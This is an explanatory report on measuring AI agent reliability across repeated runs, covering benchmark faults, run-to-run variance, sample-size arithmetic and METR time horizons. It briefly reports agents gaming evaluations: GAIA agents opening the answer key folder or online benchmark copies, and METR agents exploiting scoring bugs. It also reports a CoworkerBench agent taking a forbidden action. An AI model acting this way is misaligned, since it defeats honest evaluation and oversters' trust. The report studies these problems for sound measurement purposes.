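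Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. The team suggests that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. They add that differences in difficulty or test procedure may also contribute. With a sample of only 26 tasks, chance can also move a score by several points.

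In late November 2026 the Princeton dashboard still covered the same 15 models. The most recent were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April or May. They were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

Rabanser and colleagues also report a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents choose similar types of action from run to run but perform them in a different order. Across the 15 agents on the leaderboard, the average similarity is 0.84 for the mix of actions and 0.70 for their order. Part of this gap comes from the formulas, because the order score can't exceed the mix score for any pair of runs. For example, if two ten-step runs differ in a single action, their order score falls to 0.9, while their mix score can stay above 0.99. The gap alone is therefore weak evidence of unstable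 planning. A better test would compare the order score with the score the same actions would get in random order.

Larger models were generally more robust, safer and better calibrated than smaller ones, but smaller models were often equally or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Another explanation is that smaller models fail more tasks on every run, which the formula counts as consistent. They suggest a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

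Most models coped well with tool failures and reformatted data but were more sensitive to reworded instructions. The result for tool failures may overstate how well the models handle them. The team's software starts a fault on 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retries up to three times itself, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

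Newer models also estimate their overall success rate better than older ones. On GAIA, however, they are no better at identifying which tasks they failed, and someone deciding which results to check would need that information.

### Newer models at a simulated workplace

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs for later models. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent spends a simulated workday in a job such as auditing or logistics, with colleagues played by a separate language model. The work is technically easy, but it is hard to know whose approval the agent needs, what it may promise and what it must keep private. A run passes only if it meets all of the task's checks, some of which require an action and some of which forbid one.

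OpenAI's Astra 6.2, at its highest reasoning effort, had the best single-run success rate, 68.2%. On the 94 tasks for which it had three graded runs, it succeeded at least once on 84.0% and every time on 50.0%. It therefore solved 32 tasks in some runs but not others. On 16 of those tasks, a failing run included an action that the task forbade.

In one of the inconsistent tasks, the agent acts as a television programming director. A network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show, and the agent must not offer the advertiser another slot until the sales manager agrees. The agent passed every check in one run. In the other two it emailed the offer too early, and in one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer. The task still counts as solved under pass@3, which requires only one success in three runs.

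Barres and colleagues also report how often two runs at the same task agree, which makes it possible to test whether weak agents are really more consistent. Some agreement is due to chance, because two runs by an agent that nearly always fails will usually both fail. They correct for this with Fleiss' kappa, which takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the overall success rate, and divides the result by its maximum possible value. For pass-or-fail results, kappa is essentially the intraclass correlation.

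| Model and reasoning effort | Single-run success | Solved at least once in 3 | Solved all 3 times | Two runs agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2, max | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 77.3% | 0.47 |
| Fable 5.2, max | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% | 70.0% | 0.39 |
| Astra 6, max | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek 4.1, low | 16.0% | 36.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% | 0.22 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, high | 13.7% | 28.0% | 3.0% | 83.3% | 0.29 |

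Much of the apparent consistency of weak agents comes from repeated failure. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's runs agree more often than Astra 6.2's, but an agent with MiMo-V2.6-Pro's success rate would reach 76.4% agreement by chance. Astra 6.2 is ahead once we correct for chance agreement. The same correction moves the agent with 16.7% accuracy on Princeton's leaderboard from fifth place into the bottom half, if we treat the leaderboard's figures as coming from one pool of tasks.

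The correction doesn't remove the difference between Astra 6 and its successor. Astra 6.2 solved many more tasks in a single run, but its kappa was 0.47 (95% interval 0.32–0.61), against 0.72 (0.61–0.82) for Astra 6. More reasoning had a similar effect on Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Between low and maximum effort, the share of tasks it never solved fell from 62.5% to 29.0%, while the share it always solved rose from 7.3% to 24.0% and the share it solved only sometimes rose from 30.2% to 47.0%. An improving agent may pass through a stage in which it can solve many more tasks but solves few of them every time.

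Some of this variation comes from the simulated colleagues, who word their own replies, so runs of the same task always differ slightly. The grading model varies little. When Barres and colleagues had it grade 1,057 runs three times each, it gave the same verdict on 98.1% of them. They also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so the benchmark leaves out the routine work that agents always get right.

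### The same gap in code, analysis and desktop work

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks that involve answering questions about a codebase, writing tests or restructuring code. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness succeeded in 43.5% of single runs and solved 29.2% of the tasks in all three runs. In a minimal harness, it succeeded in 38.0% of single runs and solved 28.9% of the tasks in all three. Codex therefore raised the single-run success rate by 5.5 percentage points, but raised the share of tasks solved every time by only 0.3 points.

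In the same study, two Anthropic models had similar single-run accuracy but differed more in consistency. In the company's Claude Code harness, Opus 4.6 scored 34.9% on single runs and Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.6%. Opus solved 22.9% of tasks all three times, compared with 14.4% for Sonnet. A developer who compared only their single-run accuracy might consider them nearly interchangeable.

An agent can have a low pass^k because it fails the same tasks every time, rather than because it is inconsistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 97 industrial data-analysis tasks. The agents had to check at each stage whether the data justified the next analysis, and stop or change course if it didn't. Depending on the agent, 23–37% of tasks had at least one success in three runs, and 10–29% had three. Each agent therefore failed 63–77% of the tasks in all three runs.

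On the 18 tasks that required a change of course, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best agent scored two out of 18. Most agents made the same error. In 216 of 234 first attempts, they calculated how well a manufacturing process met its specifications after their own check had shown that the process was unstable. Only six first attempts followed the correct route. Outcome consistency would be close to 1 on these tasks. The grading is strict because Peng and colleagues count a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Experts who read a sample of 32 such failures found that 15 of the reports had withheld the invalid result or used an acceptable substitute.

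In desktop work, some of the inconsistency comes from the instructions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a series of experiments that built on the ten-run test of GPT-5 on OSWorld. They suspected that vague instructions let an agent choose a different reasonable interpretation in each run, and that the grader accepts only some of these interpretations. When they rewrote the tasks to state what counts as success, GPT-5's single-run success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and the share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

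Claude Sonnet 4.6 also improved, from 61.2% to 67.3% of tasks solved every time. The rewritten instructions drew on the grading scripts, which a real user wouldn't have, so these gains are probably larger than a user would get just by writing instructions carefully. Even so, unclear requests cause some of the apparent unreliability of agents.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also found that consistency can improve with hardly any gain in accuracy. For each task, they summarised the successes and failures of Kimi K2.5's earlier runs in a plan, then gave the model that plan for later runs. Its single-run success rate rose only from 55.5% to 56.7%, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 38.2% to 43.5%.

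### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Unless an agent is perfect, its accuracy does not determine its reliability. Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in whether they fail on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues concede in an appendix that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always expressing full confidence. They consider this practically irrelevant because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

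The outcome-consistency formula shows how much room there is for such differences. For an agent with average accuracy *a*, the lowest possible score is (2a − 1)², which it gets if every task is equally hard for it:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

An agent must therefore become consistent well before its accuracy reaches 100%. At 70–80%, where the best agents on Princeton's leaderboard are, an agent can still be very inconsistent, so Rabanser and colleagues are right about current agents on current benchmarks. Their point about ever-harder benchmarks is less convincing as a guide to practice, because a retailer's refund requests don't get harder each time a new model comes out. An agent that goes from 80% to 99% on those requests will become consistent even if nobody aims for it.

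Another objection is that variation can be useful. An agent that knows several ways to finish a task may cope better with an obstacle than one that always follows the same steps. Rabanser and colleagues also accept this, but answer that users can reweight or drop any measure that conflicts with their purpose. A company that must audit its agent's work may want the same steps every time, while one that only needs the result may not care. Reweighting can help a company choose an agent, but the headline trend still uses the default weights. Under those weights, actions and costs make up two-thirds of the consistency score, so an agent that succeeds every time by different routes loses points.

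There is also little evidence that making an agent repeat its steps makes its results dependable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had three open models follow one fixed plan per task and removed the randomness in their word choice. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.8% for OpenCUA but hardly changed for the other two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 67.3% to 63.2% when it received plans based on its own earlier runs.

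The most serious difficulty is that the size of the lag depends on how it is measured. Reliability scores fall in a narrow range. Princeton's least accurate agent scores 0.69 on reliability, partly because almost every agent is near the ceiling on robustness, and the highest score is 0.87. Accuracy on the same leaderboard runs from 16.7% to 80.0%, so the reliability line will almost inevitably be flatter when the two share a chart. The reliability measures also aren't independent of accuracy, since the six most accurate agents are the six most reliable.

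Whether reliability improved from Astra 6 to Astra 6.2 at maximum effort depends on the measure. Single-run success rose by 18 points. The share of tasks solved every time rose by 10 points, a difference that Barres and colleagues couldn't distinguish from chance. Agreement between runs fell by almost 9 points. For someone who wants to delegate work, the share solved every time is the most relevant of the three, and it has probably been rising, though more slowly than single-run accuracy.

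The benchmark can also affect measured consistency. In early tests on GAIA, the Princeton team found that the answer key was in a folder the agents could open, and that some agents went to copies of the benchmark online. An agent that finds the answers in some runs but not others will look inconsistent for reasons unrelated to its ability. The team blocked these routes before the final paper.

The case for measuring reliability separately is stronger for particular behaviours than for the overall score. Across nine models, Barres and colleagues found that more reasoning led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to refrain from something forbidden. They also found that, across 15 models, success at keeping confidences correlated only weakly (0.30) with an index of general capability compiled by the research group Epoch AI, while success on all other checks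 correlated strongly (0.87). The result for confidences rests on just 36 checks, the ones on which human reviewers and the grading model agreed least, but the differences between models were fairly stable from one half of the tasks to the other.

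## Why identical runs differ, and how many are needed

An agent's runs can differ even when the model, harness and task stay the same. Some of this variation comes from the agent and some from the test, which may have an erratic simulated customer or a wrong answer key. A tester who can't tell the two apart may blame the agent for flaws in the test. The amount of variation also determines how many runs are needed to show that one agent is better than another, or that an agent almost never fails.

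### From tokens to graders

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then draws one at random. Raising a setting called *temperature* gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

Even at temperature zero, where a model should produce the same output every time, its output sometimes varies. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. Rabanser and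 colleagues list batch size among the reasons why agents vary at temperature zero.

Tools also add variation, because a website may change or a server may respond too late. Test designers can remove much of this variation. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), every run gets a fresh copy of the task's files, and only the web research tasks use live search. *ContractBench* (2026), which limits both an agent's steps and its simulated time, reports that 86.6% of 733 model-task pairs had the same result in all three runs. Most of the disagreement came from eight tasks in which success depends on timing. Three matching runs are weak evidence of consistency, though, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would get three identical results 73% of the time.

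Yao and colleagues made the simulated customer in τ-bench random by design. They set its temperature to 1 and the agent's to 0, so that the same request would be worded differently each time. But a simulated customer can also make mistakes. For *τ²-bench* (2025), a successor that added technical support for mobile phones, annotators read 200 conversations and found customer errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the phone ones. Most errors were harmless, but in 13%, 12% and 6% of the conversations, respectively, an error prevented the agent from completing the task. If such errors occur at random, even a perfect agent would have an airline pass^4 of only about 57% (0.87⁴). The rate was lower for phones, probably because the customer there operates a simulated handset, which restricts what it can do.

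*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a simulated customer that never raised its retail problem and instead sent the agent unrelated writing requests and attempts to get around its safety rules. The agent kept refusing and trying to verify the customer's identity, and the run failed. Newer simulators aren't necessarily better. In *SEATauBench* (2026), a language model reviewed 150 English airline conversations and found critical customer errors in 38 of them, or 25%. The model may have been stricter than τ²-bench's human annotators, so its rate isn't directly comparable with theirs.

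The set-up of the simulated customer may even affect which agent looks better. On the retail tasks of *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same kind, gpt-oss-120b scored 75.7% and Kimi-K3 scored 49.1%. On a Japanese version of SEATauBench, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.9% and Kimi-K3 scored 69.0%. The two benchmarks give the simulated customer different instructions, but they also differ in other ways, so the customer may not fully explain the reversal.

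A language model that grades runs can give different verdicts on the same run, although the grader in CoworkerBench rarely did. A program that inspects a database or runs a project's tests gives the same verdict every time, even when that verdict is wrong. *Beyond pass@1* uses programs wherever possible because of this consistency.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured how much these sources matter for coding agents. They tested three open models, which were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training in coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model worked in a minimal harness called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, at both a recommended temperature and zero. They ran each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified ten times in each of the twelve configurations, producing 60,000 trajectories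 containing 25.6 billion tokens.

The best of the ten single-run scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored between 21.4% and 26.4%, so a developer comparing two single runs could have seen a five-point improvement without having changed anything.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature: average (standard deviation) | Temperature zero: average (standard deviation) |
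|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread for any of the six agents, and the spread was larger for four of them. Ten scores are too few to establish that a temperature of zero increases the spread, because each standard deviation in the table is uncertain by about a quarter. Still, it clearly isn't a reliable way to make scores more consistent, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

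Small differences between runs can grow because the model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs and found that the first difference usually came within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero.

In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Paginator, a class in the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the model planned to search for the Paginator class in one run and to check the Django source code in the other. In the first run, it guessed the file's location and searched only that file, while in the second it searched the whole directory. It found the right file both times, but in the first run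 it put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it looked at more of the code and solved the task.

Although nearly every pair of runs soon diverges, more than three-quarters of pairs still end with the same result. If *p* is the chance of success on a task, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies that p(1 − p) averages about 0.11 (500 × 0.015²). Two runs of the same task end differently with probability 2p(1 − p), or about 22% on average.

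Variation between runs helps an agent that can retry and hurts one that can't. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run (pass@1), 52.9% in at least one of five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, at 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% respectively.

All three models are well behind the frontier of late 2026, and a stronger agent would probably vary less on these tasks. If an agent solves 95% of 500 tasks on average, the standard deviation of its single-run score can't exceed about 1 point. With 50 tasks the limit is about 3 points, so variation between runs can still be a problem on small benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, but they didn't test this. Neither of their harnesses summarises old context, though many commercial ones do.

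### Faults of the test

Running more trials averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct for a wrong answer key. In *SABER*, a study for Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task in τ-bench and found many errors. One airline answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allowed this only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer didn't want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed. A retail answer key required the agent to exchange an item for an identical one, although the shop's rules required a different version.

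Other tasks were too vague. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file and the grader accepted only one. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. They estimated that faults in the data limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks.

Because of this audit, Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks from their main results, and accuracy rose sharply. The highest score is 58.8% on Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard, which covers all 50 tasks, and 83.1% on Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard, which covers only the remaining 26. Agents' confidence also matched their results better, because wrong answer keys had made agents look overconfident when they were sure of correct answers.

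Consistency barely changed. On each leaderboard, the 13 listed agents had the same result in all five runs on an average of 52% of tasks. A likely explanation is that the two kinds of fault have opposite effects on measured consistency. A wrong answer key raises it because a competent agent fails every time, while a vague instruction lowers it because success then depends on luck.

Part of the rise in accuracy may come from losing hard tasks, since complicated tasks are easier to write incorrectly. Cuadron and colleagues avoided this problem by repairing the tasks instead of dropping them:

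| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last to first. The corrected instructions are also more detailed, so the tasks may have become easier as well as fairer, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-5 gained so much more than Qwen3-Thinking.

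τ²-bench kept the faulty airline and retail tasks. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released τ³-bench with corrections from Amazon's audit and from other users, including Anthropic. The maintainers reported fixes to 27 airline tasks and 26 retail tasks. They corrected answer keys that contradicted the policy, added missing payment methods and closed loopholes that had let agents reach the right result by an unintended route. In the models they retested, airline scores rose by about 14 to 20 points, while retail scores changed by anything from a slight fall to a gain of 5.5 points. A τ-bench score is therefore hard to interpret without the version of the tasks.

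### Changing the conditions on purpose

*ReliabilityBench* adds the rewording and tool failures that τ-bench leaves out. Its 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checks the final state of the data. One task is to book a meeting called "Review" for nine o'clock on a certain date. The calendar should end up with the same entry however the request is worded.

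Light rewording replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats or reorders the requirements. Medium rewording also paraphrases the request, adds irrelevant details and includes corrections partway through. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with medium rewording. The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain because there were only 20 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also found that many models are sensitive to rewording.

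The benchmark also makes 15–20% of tool calls fail or return faulty data. Agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs when the only fault was rate limiting (a service refusing requests because it had received too many), 98.75% when the only fault was a timeout, and 96.25% with a mixture of faults. The paper concludes that rate limiting does the most damage. However, each type of fault was tested in only 80 runs, so the results for rate limiting and the mixture differed by just two runs.

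*ReliabilityBench* advises readers to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. That goes beyond its evidence, since the largest drop it measured, with reworded requests and tool faults combined, was about 13 points. Both models it tested are old, and it ran each combination of task and conditions only twice. Its method is more valuable than its numbers, because a company can reword its own requests and make its own tools fail, then measure how much its agent's success rate changes.

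### When the agent itself changes

A developer who uses a hosted agent doesn't control when it changes. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced several weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7 after users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. On March 26, it released a change meant to save time when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The agent gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep final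 responses under 100 words and text between tool calls under 25. This made the agent worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

None of these changes altered the models or affected developers who used them directly through Anthropic's API. A benchmark of Opus 4.6 outside Claude Code would have missed all three.

Anthropic's own evaluations initially missed the problems too. The memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which never happens in an ordinary benchmark run, and two unrelated internal changes made it harder to reproduce. The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, but only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the instructions one at a time.

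A tester can guard against such changes by recording the version and date of every run and alternating runs between the agents being compared. If the tester runs one agent in March and the other in April, a change in the service can look like a difference between the agents.

### Detecting a 3-point difference

A 3-point drop in score is easy to miss. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single-run scores from the same agent will differ by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. If one agent really is 3 points better than another, running each task once with each agent has only about a 29% chance of producing a statistically significant difference.

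Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of runs per task that each agent needs:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single-run score and Δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called the *power* of the test. For a 3-point difference and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula gives 2 × 1.4² = 3.92, so each agent needs four runs at every task. On SWE-Bench-Verified, that is 2,000 runs per agent.

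The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected, so a 2-point difference takes nine runs per task and a 1-point difference takes 36. The formula applies when σ is known. A tester who has to estimate σ from the same few scores needs about six runs per task, not four, to detect the 3-point difference.

### More tasks or more runs?

Those four runs per task would show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it is better on similar tasks outside the benchmark. As with a single agent's score, that wider claim also depends on the number of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation between runs "prediction noise" and the variation due to the choice of tasks "data noise".

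For two agents that attempt the same tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores is

(V + 2W / n) / M

where *M* is the number of tasks and *n* is the number of runs per task for each agent. *W* is the average of p(1 − p), or about 0.11 in the example above. *V* measures how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task. It is small for two versions of the same agent and larger for agents with different strengths.

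Wang's measurements give an idea of its size. For two training runs of a model that began from the same point, the data noise on SWE-Bench-Verified was about a sixth of the prediction noise, measured as standard errors. For different finished models on a set of mathematics problems, it was typically less than half. Using a sixth for similar agents and a half for different ones, this is what it takes to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power:

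| Runs per task | Similar agents: tasks needed | Similar agents: runs per agent | Different agents: tasks needed | Different agents: runs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,970 | 1,970 | 2,396 | 2,396 |
| 2 | 1,012 | 2,024 | 1,438 | 2,876 |
| 5 | 437 | 2,185 | 863 | 4,315 |
| 10 | 245 | 2,450 | 671 | 6,710 |

If new tasks took no work to create, running each one once would always be the most efficient choice, but someone usually has to write and check them. For similar agents, repeating tasks is almost as efficient. Running 437 tasks five times each takes only 11% more runs than running 1,970 tasks once each. For different agents, repetition soon stops helping. The evaluation would need about 480 tasks even with unlimited runs of each, and with 500 tasks it would need more than 90 runs per task for each agent.

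The right balance also depends on the agent. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with a budget of five runs each. If all five runs at each task would end the same way, the last four add no information, but a tester can't know that from one run per task. It is therefore worth using part of the budget for repeated runs, and estimating pass^k or consistency requires them.

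The number of tasks needed to compare two agents depends on the benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) used published results to find what share of a benchmark's tasks would usually lead to the same conclusion as the full set. That share was 15% for AppWorld, 25% for τ-bench and 90% for SWE-Bench-Verified. For SWE-Bench Lite, a smaller collection of coding issues, even 95% of the tasks left 27% of comparisons unresolved, but 35% of the tasks were enough to determine whether two agents differed by more than 10 points.

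### Showing that an agent almost never fails

Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. If the true success rate were exactly 99%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so the company needs 299 successes in a row. If one run fails, it needs 473 runs in total, with no other failures.

For short conversations this is cheap. A τ²-bench conversation cost about 15 cents with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer, so 299 of them would cost about $43. If each run takes eight hours, the same test takes 2,392 hours of work:

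| Success rate to show | Successes needed with no failures | Time at eight hours per run, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 10 days |
| 95% | 59 | 20 days |
| 99% | 299 | 100 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 2.7 years |

At an assumed price of $10 an hour, the 99% test would cost almost $24,000. The agent's true success rate would also have to be well above 99% for it to have a good chance of passing. At 99.5%, it would succeed in all 299 runs only 22% of the time, and at 99.9%, it would do so 74% of the time.

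The test has to be as reliable as the agent is required to be. If a simulated customer or a faulty grader spoils 1% of runs at random, even a perfect agent has only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs. The company can examine each failure and exclude those the test caused, but it then has to check the successes just as carefully, or its errors will all favour the agent.

Each of the 299 runs should be on a different task, drawn at random from the work the agent will do. Fifteen successful runs on each of 20 tasks would also give 300 successes, but they would mostly show that the agent can do those 20 tasks. With only 20 tasks, the company couldn't rule out that the agent always fails on as many as 14% of the others.

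Running many copies at once doesn't reduce the cost, but it shortens the wait, which matters for a hosted agent because its provider can change it before the runs finish. Running 299 eight-hour runs one after another would take about 100 days, and Anthropic made and reversed all three of its changes to Claude Code within 47 days.

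## Task length in human working time

Longer tasks are more expensive to repeat, and agents are more likely to fail them. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and fits a curve to show how an agent's success falls as length increases. The agent's time horizon is the length at which the curve gives it a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. This is one of the best-known measurements of AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's chart of horizons over time with helping to prompt calls to slow AI development, including calls from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

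### From human times to a curve

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used in the first part of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that checks the result, and none requires prior knowledge of a particular company or codebase.

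METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and a typical task gets about four attempts. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 30 minutes, one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 240, or about 76 minutes. The ordinary average would be 110 minutes because the slowest person has more influence on it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used a figure from an expert instead.

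To test an agent, METR first chooses a harness using a small, separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, with limits on tokens and time. Agents sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a fault in the program that scores them, so METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for signs of cheating in the trajectories. Several people review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens to finish.

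The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), which is 1 at a 50% chance and 4 at an 80% chance. Because the formula uses the logarithm of *t*, each doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor. The parameter *b* sets how steeply success falls, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, and it calculates intervals by refitting the curve to thousands of random resamples of the data.

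### GPT-5's horizon at different success rates

In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes. A user of the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), relayed METR's 80% horizon as 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*. The curve has two unknowns, so these two points determine it.

Going from 137 minutes down to 25 takes log₂(137/25) = 2.454 halvings. Over that distance the logarithm of the odds rises from 0 to ln 4, or 1.386. The slope *b* is therefore 1.386 / 2.454, or about 0.565, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.565, or about 0.57. To find any other horizon, we divide the logarithm of the required odds by the slope, and halve 137 minutes that many times:

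| Success rate | Odds | Halvings from 137 minutes | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 4 | 2.45 | 25 min |
| 90% | 9 | 3.89 | 9 min |
| 95% | 19 | 5.21 | 3.7 min |
| 99% | 99 | 8.13 | 29 seconds |

The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. An agent can have a horizon of more than two hours at one success rate and half a minute at another, so the headline figure would badly mislead someone who needs 99% reliability.

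The half-minute figure is only an extrapolation, however. An 80% horizon of 20 minutes instead of 25 would give a 99% horizon of 14 seconds, and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes would give 54 seconds. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon alone ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it can't measure them with its current tasks. It would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, in line with the 299 successes needed to show 99% reliability. METR adds that these tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them. They would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would have to estimate every agent's 99% horizon as zero. This problem doesn't show in the fitted curve, which always rises towards 100% as tasks get shorter.

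The 80% horizon also depends partly on how an agent performs on very long tasks. An agent that improves at these tasks has a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even though it has become no worse at anything. METR acknowledges this and says the 80% figure was originally an afterthought. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

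### Difficulty, measured in human hours

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. METR doesn't report how long agents take because that depends heavily on the harness and on the company running the model.

A long horizon is evidence of coherence only if the long tasks can't be split into short ones, so METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task. It also doesn't count finding one fact in a text of ten million words as a long task, because many readers could each search a part.

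The rule becomes hard to apply to very long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that several people couldn't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, because each action depends on everything before it. But for a project that would take one person a month, a team could write a design document, assign the checkout page to one member and the inventory page to another, and finish sooner. If all large projects could be split like this, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size.

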